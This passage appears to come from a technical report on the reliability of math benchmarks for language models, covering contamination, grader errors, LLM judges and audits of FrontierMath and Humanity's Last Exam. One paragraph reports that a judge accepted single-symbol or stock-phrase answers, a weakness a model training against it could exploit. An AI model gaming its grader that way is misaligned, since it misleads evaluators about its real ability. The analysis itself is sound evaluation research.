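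The comparison also works only if the two groups are equally difficult. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs: five held-out problems (25% of that group) and three shared ones (11%). This difference could also be chance, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. Faulty problems may have distorted the comparison further, since Epoch AI later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

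Running a model from a company without access to the shared problems would help separate the two explanations. If that model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the difference in difficulty would explain GPT-5.4 Pro's result. If it scored 50 points higher, access might have helped GPT-5.4 Pro on the shared problems.

On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction contamination would cause, but p is about 0.2, and the true advantage on shared problems could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +25 points. This set is larger than Tier 4, so it can detect smaller effects, but OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems, so even the held-out ones are not entirely unseen.

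### When a model looks up the mathematics

Even when a problem is kept private, a model can solve it by finding a published theorem that settles it. This seems to have happened with one of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 Tier 4 solutions, which drew on a 2011 preprint. Not counting that solution would lower the model's score from 38% to 35% (17 out of 48).

Epoch AI has good reason to allow web search on FrontierMath. The problems are not public, so a search can find only mathematics that a human solver could also read, and finding a relevant old paper is a useful research skill. But when a model finds such a paper, the problem no longer measures what its author intended. The author, who did not know of the preprint, must have assumed when judging the difficulty that the solver would have to work everything out.

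The First Proof benchmark lets models use the internet but tries beforehand to remove problems with easily found solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom's offline library gives models access to much of the published literature but not to solutions posted after the benchmark's release.

Epoch AI could test how much the search mattered by running the problem again without web access. If the model still used the theorem, it probably knew it from training. If it failed, the search may have been essential, but one failure would be weak evidence because results vary between runs. When Epoch AI ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, only one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

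## Testing the grader

A grader has to find the final answer in the model's output and decide whether it equals the key. It can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Let fn be the share of right answers it rejects and fp the share of wrong answers it accepts. A model that truly solves a share p of the items then scores

score = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp = fp + (1 − fn − fp)p.

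If a grader rejects a fraction fn of correct answers and accepts a fraction fp of wrong ones, the measured gap between two models is 1 − fn − fp times the true gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based program had fn = 10.4% and fp = 0, and an LLM judge had fn = 16.2% and fp = 33.6%. A true gap of 30 points would appear as 27 points with that program and as 15 with that judge. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models, which is often untrue because models format their answers differently.

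### Finding the final answer

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, used to require every response to end with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." Many models put their answers in a box instead, and the grader marked them wrong. In 2025 Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 submitted models with a newer program, Math-Verify. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), scores on the 1,324 hardest MATH problems rose by 4.66 points on average, and those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. Some of the gain came from better comparison of answers rather than better extraction.

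*Entropy Regularization* (2026) advises against grading the last number in a response when the grader finds no boxed answer. If the correct answer is 15, an unfinished solution that breaks off after "the 6 multiples of 15" would pass. A correct response that ends "so 47 of the 100 integers qualify" would fail, because its last number is 100.

Reading only the last box can also cause a grader to mark correct answers wrong. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is the maximum value, 3√2/4. In all eight attempts, a model boxed this value and then boxed the points where the maximum occurs. The grader read only the second box each time and gave the model 0 out of 8.

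### Comparing answers by rule

The simplest grader compares two strings, which works for whole numbers and little else. *Entropy Regularization* describes a typical improvement. The program first strips units, spacing commands and other formatting from both answers and compares the results. If they differ, it compares them as decimals and allows a difference of 10⁻⁶. Finally, it passes both to a computer algebra system, which subtracts one from the other and simplifies. For the conical flask problem in Omni-MATH, (3 + √93)/6 − (1/2 + √93/6) simplifies to 0, so this program would accept the answer that the benchmark's judge rejected.

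Each of these steps can fail. The following examples come from Hugging Face's account, *TinyV* (2025), *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) and Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026).

| Key | Submitted answer | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 with a full stop after it | Math-Verify rejected it | Xin |
| (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) | A plus sign made the strings differ | *TinyV* |
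| {1, 4} | {1} ∪ {1, 4} | The program could not compare sets | Hugging Face |
| 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The same equation | The program read only the 0 | Hugging Face |
| x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 | x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 | An automatic proof of equivalence failed | *Beyond Theorem Proving* |
| 7/15 | 0.4667 | The program allowed no rounding | *Beyond Theorem Proving* |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | The program allowed too much rounding | Xin |

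Whether 0.4667 should count as 7/15 depends on the question, so the problem statement has to specify the precision. The algebra system that compares answers can also crash or run for a very long time. *HARP* (2024) reports that the widely used SymPy failed on any LaTeX answer with a comma, so its checker splits such answers and compares the parts. The checker also stops any comparison after 10 seconds.

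Xin measured the rate of such errors without using human-labeled answers. A program rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal, so every rejection of a rewritten key is an error.

| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Exact, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
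| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default Math-Verify's failures. The second grader's failures were all crashes, so a rerun with a better parser might recover them. Real models do not produce every kind of rewriting equally often, so a model graded by Math-Verify would not necessarily lose a fifth of its points. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that Math-Verify could alter an answer key it read directly, and that putting the key in a box first prevented this.

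The 10,001 error came from a tolerance of 0.01% of the key. Xin found that the grader rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was above 10,000. Under the same rule, a grader would accept any whole number within about 415,000 of 4,151,879,777, the key to one IMO-AnswerBench item. Graders should compare whole numbers exactly.

Rule-based graders seldom accept wrong answers on real model output, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of them on responses to problems from four datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers, and about 78% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected right answers more often when the responses came from stronger models, which solve harder problems that tend to have more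 complicated answers. A benchmark that uses such a grader therefore understates the scores of the best models most.

### Submitting a program instead of text

FrontierMath avoids most of these parsing problems. According to Epoch AI, the prompt names the type of answer required, such as an integer or a SymPy object. The model then submits a Python function called `answer` that takes no arguments and returns an object of that type. For the flask problem, it could submit this:

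```
def answer():
    from sympy import sqrt, Rational
    return Rational(1, 2) + sqrt(93)/6
```

The submitted function must print nothing and finish within 30 seconds on ordinary hardware. The grader does not have to extract an answer from prose or resolve whether "1/2x" means x/2 or 1/(2x). The time limit also rules out answers that search endlessly.

The format suits only answers that Python can represent. Luong and colleagues object that it narrows the range of usable problems and leaves a benchmark vulnerable to small formatting or syntax errors. A model that finds the right value can still lose the point if it returns a decimal when the key is exact, or if it never submits its answer. FrontierMath's grader needed a fix in January 2026.

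A custom script can also check the properties of an answer instead of comparing it with a key. Suppose a question asks for any two whole numbers m and n, both above 100, such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². There are infinitely many answers, including (206, 987), because 206 × 987 − 1 = 203,321 and 206² + 987² = 1,016,605 = 5 × 203,321. A script can test the division for whatever pair the model submits. But it has to test every condition in the question, because a script that leaves out "above 100" will accept (1, 2).

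### LLM judges

An LLM judge can recognise that "all real numbers except −4" means the same as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), which few rule-based programs could do.

The judge's instructions settle many doubtful cases. On MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues tell the judge to treat the key as authoritative and not to solve the problem or repair the model's answer. It should accept equivalent fractions, renamed variables and sets listed in a different order, but accept approximations only if the question or the key permits them. It should also treat the response as data, so that instructions in the response cannot change the grading rules.

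Luong and colleagues built a similar judge for IMO-AnswerBench from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It writes down the key and the extracted answer, and must try to prove them equal before concluding that they differ. The team compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

| | Judge said wrong | Judge said right |
|---|---|---|
| Human said wrong | 274 | 1 |
| Human said right | 8 | 517 |

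The two agreed on 791 of the 800 solutions (98.9%). The judge's errors would lower the combined score of the two models from 65.6% to 64.8%, which is small compared with most differences between models. This agreement is good evidence for the judge on this benchmark, but the benchmark's makers had rewritten the answers to be easy to compare. For example, they shortened "P ≡ −1 or P(x) = x + 1 for all x ∈ ℤ" to "P(x) = −1, P(x) = x + 1". Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own solutions, and we can't tell whether this mattered without separate figures for o3.

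Automatic graders disagree more often when answers take more varied forms. Wang and colleagues graded 997 responses with both a rule-based program and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the program rejected, and rejected one that the program accepted. Of the 127, 2 were among the 299 responses to AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, and 125 were among the 698 responses to problems with more varied answers.

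One of the researchers then examined 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing which grader had given which verdict. Six responses ended too early to judge. In 18 of the other 34, the answer was right but the program had failed to recognise it. In 6 the key was faulty, and in 10 the judge had accepted an answer that it should have rejected. When the program reported that it could not read an answer, the program or the key was at fault in 21 of 22 cases. When the response contained no boxed answer, the judge was wrong in 8 of 9 cases, each time because it gave credit for reasoning that stopped before reaching an answer.

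Gupta and Joshi's survey reports an experiment in which Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, accepted responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. This matters most when a model trains against the judge and can learn to exploit the weakness, but a model under evaluation can also return an empty or broken response by accident. The survey also cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding judges to a panel therefore helps much less than their number suggests.

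### The Omni-MATH-2 judge experiment

Ballon and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge changes a benchmark's results. After cleaning Omni-MATH, they had five models solve the 4,181 problems suitable for ordinary grading and put each final answer in a box. Two judges then graded every answer. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that the makers of Omni-MATH trained to grade answers. It was limited to 300 tokens per verdict, which leaves little room for algebra. The other was GPT-5 mini, with a prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam.

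The last three columns of the table show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, for all the problems and for the easiest and hardest quarters.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | All | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −6.5 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | +0.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −1.1 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
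| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −5.5 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third under Omni-Judge and first under GPT-5 mini. The gap between the two graders generally grew with difficulty, although for GPT-5 it was as large on the easiest problems as on the hardest. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge was much stricter than GPT-5 mini with three of the models and more lenient with the other two, so no fixed correction could repair its scores.

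Similar totals can also hide many disagreements. GPT-5's two scores differ by about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers. Of those, GPT-5 mini alone accepted about 190 and Omni-Judge alone about 150, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of those 338 answers. Excluding the 14 cases with a faulty key or question, Omni-Judge made 81 of the errors (96.4%) and GPT-5 mini made 3. Omni-Judge's main weakness was recognising whether two expressions are equal, which contributed to 75 of its errors.

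On items with faulty keys, however, GPT-5 mini usually gave the wrong verdict because it followed its instruction to trust the key. Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's complete answer to the question about pairs (m, n), but only because it found that the four pairs in the key belong to GPT-5's infinite family. A weak judge can thus give the right verdict by accident, so its agreement with an expert on an item with a faulty key is not evidence that the judge is reliable.

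GPT-5 mini does not seem to favour GPT-5, which comes from the same company. GPT-5 gained only a point from the change of judge, while Google's Gemini gained the most. A more serious problem is that the audit covered only answers on which the judges disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake that both made.

### A hard case

One of the disagreements concerns an olympiad problem. Arrange the numbers 1 to n in some order a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ, and find the smallest possible sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1), where min means the smaller of the two numbers. The key is itself a sum, with the numbers in descending order:

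min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + ... + min(1, 2n − 1).

GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, which is n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected this because the answer contains a rounding function and the key does not. The first few values suggest that the two are equal:

| n | Sum in the key | n(n + 1)/3 | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
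| 4 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 6.67 | 7 |

But four values are not enough. The formula n(n − 1)/2 + 1 also gives 1, 2, 4 and 7 for n = 1 to 4. For n = 5 it gives 11, while the key gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.

A short proof shows that the sum is n(n + 1)/3, rounded up when that is not an integer. The term 2i − 1 is the smaller one as long as 3i ≤ n + 2. Let k be the number of such terms. They are the first k odd numbers, which add up to k². The remaining terms count down from n − k to 1 and add up to (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2. If n = 3m, then k = m and the total is m² + m(2m + 1) = 3m² + m, which equals n(n + 1)/3. If n = 3m + 2, then k = m + 1 and the total is also n(n + 1)/3. If n = 3m + 1, then k = m + 1 and the total is 3m² + 3m + 1, which is 1/3 more than n(n + 1)/3 and is therefore that value rounded up.

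GPT-5 mini accepted the answer with an outline of this argument. Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians confirm it with the help of five language models, which is a lot of work for a single grade. A script could have quickly compared the two formulas for every n up to 100, which would be strong evidence, although not a proof. The item's author could also have avoided the difficulty by asking for the minimum when n = 100, since any grader could check an answer against the key 3,367.

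### A procedure for testing a grader

Developers can test the grader before they run any models. For each item, someone writes a few answers whose correct verdicts are known. The flask problem, with the key 1/2 + √93/6, might have these:

| Test answer | Correct verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + √93/6 | Accept | The key matches itself |
| (3 + √93)/6 inches. | Accept | Another form, a unit and a full stop |
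| (3 − √93)/6 | Reject | A wrong sign |
| 2.107 | Reject, unless the question allows rounding | Tolerance |
| A correct equation for the height, but no solution | Reject | Unfinished work |
| A single colon | Reject | Empty output |

A program can generate most of these by rewriting the key, as Xin did, and by adding 1 to keys that are whole numbers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested its LLM judge this way, with the same prompt and settings as in the real run. The judge made no errors on 200 multiple-choice cases but accepted 2 wrong or empty answers among 159 AIME cases.

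If a grader makes no errors on N test cases, its true error rate on such cases is probably below 3/N. With 300 items and four wrong answers for each, a perfect result would put the false-positive rate below 0.25%. Real responses are messier than constructed ones, so the test should continue on the models' actual output:

1. **Grade every response twice,** with a rule-based program and with an LLM judge. Huang and colleagues save money by sending the judge only the answers that the program rejects. This recovers many right answers, but it would not catch a program that accepts 10,001 for 10,000.
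2. **Have a person review every disagreement** without seeing which grader gave which verdict. At five minutes each, the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers would take about 28 hours. Many models give the same answer to the same item, so one decision can often settle several cases.
3. **Review some agreements too.** If a random sample of 200 contains no errors, the error rate among agreements is probably below 1.5%. In the Omni-MATH-2 experiment, that would still allow up to 58 wrong grades among the 3,843 answers to which both judges gave the same verdict.
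4. **Record the cause of each error.** A grader that fails to read an answer needs a new rule and a new test case. A wrong key or an ambiguous question goes back to the experts, because a better grader would only enforce the fault more consistently.
5. **Regrade all the stored responses** after any change, and publish the grader's name, version and settings with the scores. In Xin's tests, two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the same answers.

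## Auditing and correcting a benchmark after release

Even a developer who has checked the questions, answer keys and grader will release some faulty items. Many are found only later, when models are strong enough that their disagreement with a key is evidence of a possible error. An audit is a systematic re-examination of the items, usually done at that stage. FrontierMath's 2026 audit found errors in about eight times as many problems as Epoch AI had first estimated.

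### FrontierMath's error estimates

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the benchmark's release in November 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues ran second reviews on a random subsample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They considered this rate comparable to those of other large benchmarks, such as ImageNet, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

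Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the error rate at release slightly higher, at 7%. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed a 10% error rate in the article to be cautious.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement. It also corrected the public problem PLD1. Several models had correctly answered the misstated version. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, and held back new scores until people had checked them.

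Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, while the final count is 147. Even if every flag in May was valid, the full review found about 30 more faulty problems, unless it also counted milder errors.

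### What the errors did to the scores

The audit left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged. If every fault had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 172/300, or about 57%, on version 1. The maximum on Tier 4 would have been 31/50, or 62%.

GPT-5.5 Pro came close to the first limit. It set records on version 1 with 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which took the figures from Epoch AI. If it got no credit for the faulty problems, it solved about 91% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 (0.52/0.573). If it matched the answer keys for a fifth of the faulty problems, it solved 76% of the sound ones. A model can match a faulty problem's key when, for example, the statement contains a misprint but the intended question is obvious.

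Scores on version 2 are much higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro, normally the stronger model, had scored 35 points lower on version 1. The faulty problems explain most of this gap. A model that solves 75% of sound problems would have scored about 46% on version 1's Tier 4 if it earned nothing on the faulty ones. The remaining difference of about 6 points is within the standard error of a score on 48 problems, which is about 7 points.

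Epoch AI found that the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors mattered more for judging how close models were to solving the whole benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by several models, which together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%). It estimated that many more runs would raise this share to at most 70%. With 10% set aside for errors, about 20% seemed out of reach.

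According to the audit, between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound, depending on how many of the ten public ones were faulty, so models had solved about as many problems as were sound. Unless the models had matched the keys of about half the faulty problems, most of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty rather than too hard. GPT-5 also tried ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each and solved none, as we would expect if most of them had wrong keys.

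The article also predicted a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. To reach that on version 1, a model would have had to solve every sound problem and match about 30% of the faulty answer keys.

### Why the early reviews missed so much

The error rate from a second review includes only the errors that reviewers notice. If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024 and second reviewers found errors in 5%, they noticed about one in eight of the faulty problems. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI added problems after that review.

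The problems are also so hard that solving one independently in full takes a lot of work, and reading a problem alongside its solution finds fewer faults (see the section on expert review).

In 2024, models were no help in finding wrong answer keys because the best ones solved less than 2% of the problems. When models fail almost everything, a failure on a problem with a wrong key looks like any other failure. By spring 2026, the best models were solving about half of the benchmark, so a problem stood out when strong models kept agreeing on an answer that differed from the key.

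Auditors can estimate how many errors they have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose the teams examine the same 200 problems, one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%, so its 24 errors are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 60. The teams have found 42 between them, so about 18 remain. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to miss the subtlest errors. A simpler way to estimate the miss rate is to plant wrong answer keys in a few items and count how many the reviewers catch.

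### How HLE-Verified re-examined Humanity's Last Exam

According to AI World, Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, and its reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each solution. This filter raises the share of wrong answer keys, as the earlier calculation showed, and five minutes is not enough to catch many of them. FutureHouse, a research organisation, audited the biology and chemistry questions in 2025 and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*.

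In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, published a re-examination of all 2,500 items. It had two stages:

1. **Verification.** Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the rationale separately. Several models then solved each item, with eight attempts per model, and a language model compared their answers with the key. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They certified an item unchanged only if they had positive reasons to think that the problem and answer were right; finding no fault was not enough.
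2. **Repair.** Two expert teams, working independently, corrected the remaining items that seemed repairable. Each team fixed the problem first, then the solution, then the answer, and noted every change. Models could suggest further repairs. Internal experts chose one version or combined several, with as few edits as possible, and rejected any repair that changed what the item was meant to test.

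| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and certified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many revisions changed only the rationale, so the 46% is not a scoring error rate. The uncertain items stay in the dataset, each labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

Scores rose by roughly 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 points on the items with a revised problem or answer.

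| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, verified | Revised items, original | Revised items, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
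| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, as it broadly did for FrontierMath. Their average stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on items whose faulty problem statements were repaired. Low confidence may therefore help auditors choose which statements to read first, but it would not help them find wrong answer keys, because an error in the key does not appear in the question.

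### The mathematics items

The published figures for mathematics cover only the items that failed the first stage, so they overstate the error rate for the exam's mathematics as a whole. Almost all the items that failed had valid problem statements, but over a third had wrong answers. The experts left 3.6% of the answers undecided and judged 65.9% of the rationales invalid.

In physics, by contrast, only 30% of the statements in the same group were valid, and the experts could not settle about two-thirds of the physics statements. Of the defects in mathematics answers, 89.4% were incorrect values rather than incomplete or ambiguous ones. The most common fault among the defective mathematics statements (40%) was notation that distorted the meaning.

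One corrected item asks for the dimension of a space of twisted differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. In elementary terms, the space consists of all ways to choose n + 1 linear expressions L₀, ..., Lₙ in the variables x₀, ..., xₙ so that

x₀L₀ + x₁L₁ + ... + xₙLₙ = 0.

The linear expressions have (n + 1)² coefficients in total. The left side is a quadratic expression with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 terms, and the coefficient of each must be zero. That leaves (n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 free choices, which is the corrected answer. The stored formula was wrong even for small n, where a direct count is easy, so a reviewer who had tried a few small cases would have caught the error. For n = 1, the condition forces L₀ = bx₁ and L₁ = −bx₀, so b is the only free number, which matches n(n + 1)/2 = 1.

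### The October 2026 recheck

When Xing and colleagues built their set of mathematics problems with hints, they tested how reliable the certified part of HLE-Verified was. They drew 200 text-only mathematics items at random from the kept and revised groups, and three experts with graduate training reviewed each problem, answer and rationale.

The experts excluded 18 items. Their reasons included ambiguous questions, wrong or unverifiable answers, weak rationales and questions that needed exhaustive computation, so not all 18 contained errors. Of the 182 items they kept, 15 had wrong official answers. Thirteen of these were mathematical errors, and the other two were the corrupted text strings mentioned earlier.

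At least 7.5% of the certified items in the sample therefore had a wrong key, and the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 12%. Counting the excluded items raises the rate to 16.5%, with a range of about 12% to 22%. This is a high rate for a set that had already been through expert screening, repeated solving and, for many items, two repair teams.

Correcting the 15 answer keys changed the grading of 11 of GPT-5.4's answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The model's published score on the final set is 67.0% (122 of 182), which implies about 61.0% with the old keys. This six-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

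### Repairing or deleting a faulty item

Auditors have dealt with faulty items in different ways. *GAIA-Verified*, from outside mathematics, corrects GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants.

| Audit | Items | Corrected | Removed | Left in with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath version 2 | 350 | 135 | 12 | None |
| HLE-Verified | 2,500 | 1,143 | None | 689 |
| *GAIA-Verified* | 165 | 9 | 18 | None |

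*GAIA-Verified* corrected nine tasks whose only fault was a wrong answer and removed 18 that could not be repaired, which is a good general rule. If a question is sound but its answer key is wrong, the key is safe to replace once a second person has solved the question. A faulty question is harder to repair because the auditor has to know what the author meant. If the author cannot be reached and the wording allows two reasonable readings, choosing one creates a new question that may test something else.

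Deleting problems makes scores less precise, especially on small sets. Version 2 of FrontierMath has 41 private problems in Tier 4, so each is worth 2.4 points. Claude Fable 5's 88% has a standard error of about 5 points, and its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 is about five problems. Deletion can also make a benchmark easier, since the items that auditors give up on are often the hardest to check.

Labelling doubtful items avoids both problems if the headline score leaves them out. A single exam can then have a reliable core, and specialists can settle the remaining items later. But users often ignore the labels and report a score on all items.

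### Rescoring and version numbers

After a correction, the developer has to decide which old scores are still usable. This depends on what changed.

| What changed | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|
| The key or the grader | Regrade the stored answers |
| The problem statement | Run the models again on that item |
| The item was removed | Recalculate the score without it |
| The prompt, tools or token limit | Run the models again on every item |

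The two Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026 needed different rescoring methods. For the problem with the faulty grader, Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five OpenAI entries gained a point: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings. It could not reuse stored answers for the misstated problem, because the models had answered a different question. Epoch AI instead ran the corrected problem, but only on models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it.

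This shortcut saved money with little loss of accuracy. A model that solves fewer than one problem in ten would probably have failed the corrected one too. Since each of the 48 problems is worth 2.1 points, leaving such a model out lowers its expected score by at most about 0.2 points.

Changing a benchmark's settings can affect scores as much as a faulty problem can. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold and reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 under the old limit and 29% in a run under the new one, though some of that difference may be chance. Older models kept their scores from the old limit.

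Version 2 left a similar gap because Epoch AI added version 2 scores for only a selection of notable models, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A chart of progress since 2024 therefore has to stop at version 1, start at version 2, or mix two scales. Rerunning a few older models on version 2 would give enough shared points to connect the two scales.

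Version numbers are useful only if they distinguish changes that affect scores from those that don't. FrontierMath's numbering doesn't, since versions 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 were software upgrades but version 1.1.4 changed the scores of several models. A simple scheme would raise the first number whenever a problem, answer key or grader changes, and the last number for any other change. Scores should be reported with the benchmark version. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% on the 182 corrected items from Humanity's Last Exam, far above its model family's usual scores on the full exam.

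The change log should record what changed in each item. HLE-Verified marks whether the problem, the answer or the rationale changed, assigns the fault to one of 19 categories and adds a short note. The log for FrontierMath version 2 gives only how many problems were corrected and removed in each part, and in early December 2026 the log on Epoch AI's page still had only the June entry. A private benchmark cannot publish its problems, but it can list item numbers with the type of fault, which would show how many old scores a regrade could correct.

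### Paying for reports of errors

An error bounty pays anyone who finds a mistake. Epoch AI had one for FrontierMath by late 2024, yet a year later it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Most of the problems were private, so few people could look for errors in them.

The reward for finding an error also has to match the work required. Suppose checking a problem takes five hours and the published error rate is 5%. A mathematician would expect to check 20 problems, or 100 hours of work, to find an error, and at $100 an hour would want a reward of about $10,000. If the true rate is 42%, the expected work is only about 12 hours, or $1,200. Publishing an error rate that is too low therefore discourages the people who could correct it.

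Developers can avoid this by paying experts for a fixed amount of checking, in which the experts solve randomly chosen problems, and publishing the share found to be faulty. Bounties are a useful addition for public benchmarks, because many people already read the problems and may notice an error by accident.

### Whether model-led audits favour the models

One objection to audits that rely on models is that they favour the models that took part. A related objection is that they examine only the items those models fail.

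Auditing only the items that one model fails can favor that model. Suppose 100 items have wrong keys, and models A and B each independently find the true answer to 70, repeat the wrong key on 10, and give some other wrong answer on 20. If an auditor examines only the 90 items on which A is marked wrong and corrects their keys, A scores 80 on the 100 items, with 70 points for true answers and 10 for matching the remaining wrong keys. B scores about 64. A full audit would give each of them 70. If a tenth of the benchmark's items have wrong keys, the partial audit puts A 1.6 percentage points ahead of B. If 42% do, as in FrontierMath, the lead is almost 7 points. The lead would be smaller in practice because models tend to make the same mistakes.

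The recheck of HLE-Verified gives some evidence on how many wrong keys an audit of only a model's failures would miss. Experts reviewed all 200 items, regardless of how the models had answered. Correcting the 13 mathematically wrong keys did not lower GPT-5.4's score, so it had not matched any of them, and an audit of its failures alone would have included all 13. With so few cases, the true share of wrong keys that it matches could still be as high as 20%.

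The corrections in the recheck also show little sign of favoring GPT-5.4, although it had drafted the hints that the experts reviewed. GPT-5.4 was right on at least 11 of the 15 corrected items (73%), close to its 67% on the whole set. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points from HLE-Verified, near the lower end of the gains for the seven models.

The evidence on whether HLE-Verified's repairs favour models in general is less reassuring. All seven models scored within 10 points of one another on the revised items. These items make up about a quarter of the test, so the models' scores on the other items must have ranged from about 24% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. One harmless explanation is that easy questions with wrong keys passed a filter that kept whatever models failed, then became easy again once the keys were corrected. But the scores would also be close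 if the repair teams had drifted towards answers that most models give. To tell these explanations apart, experts would need to solve a sample of the revised items without seeing any model's answers.

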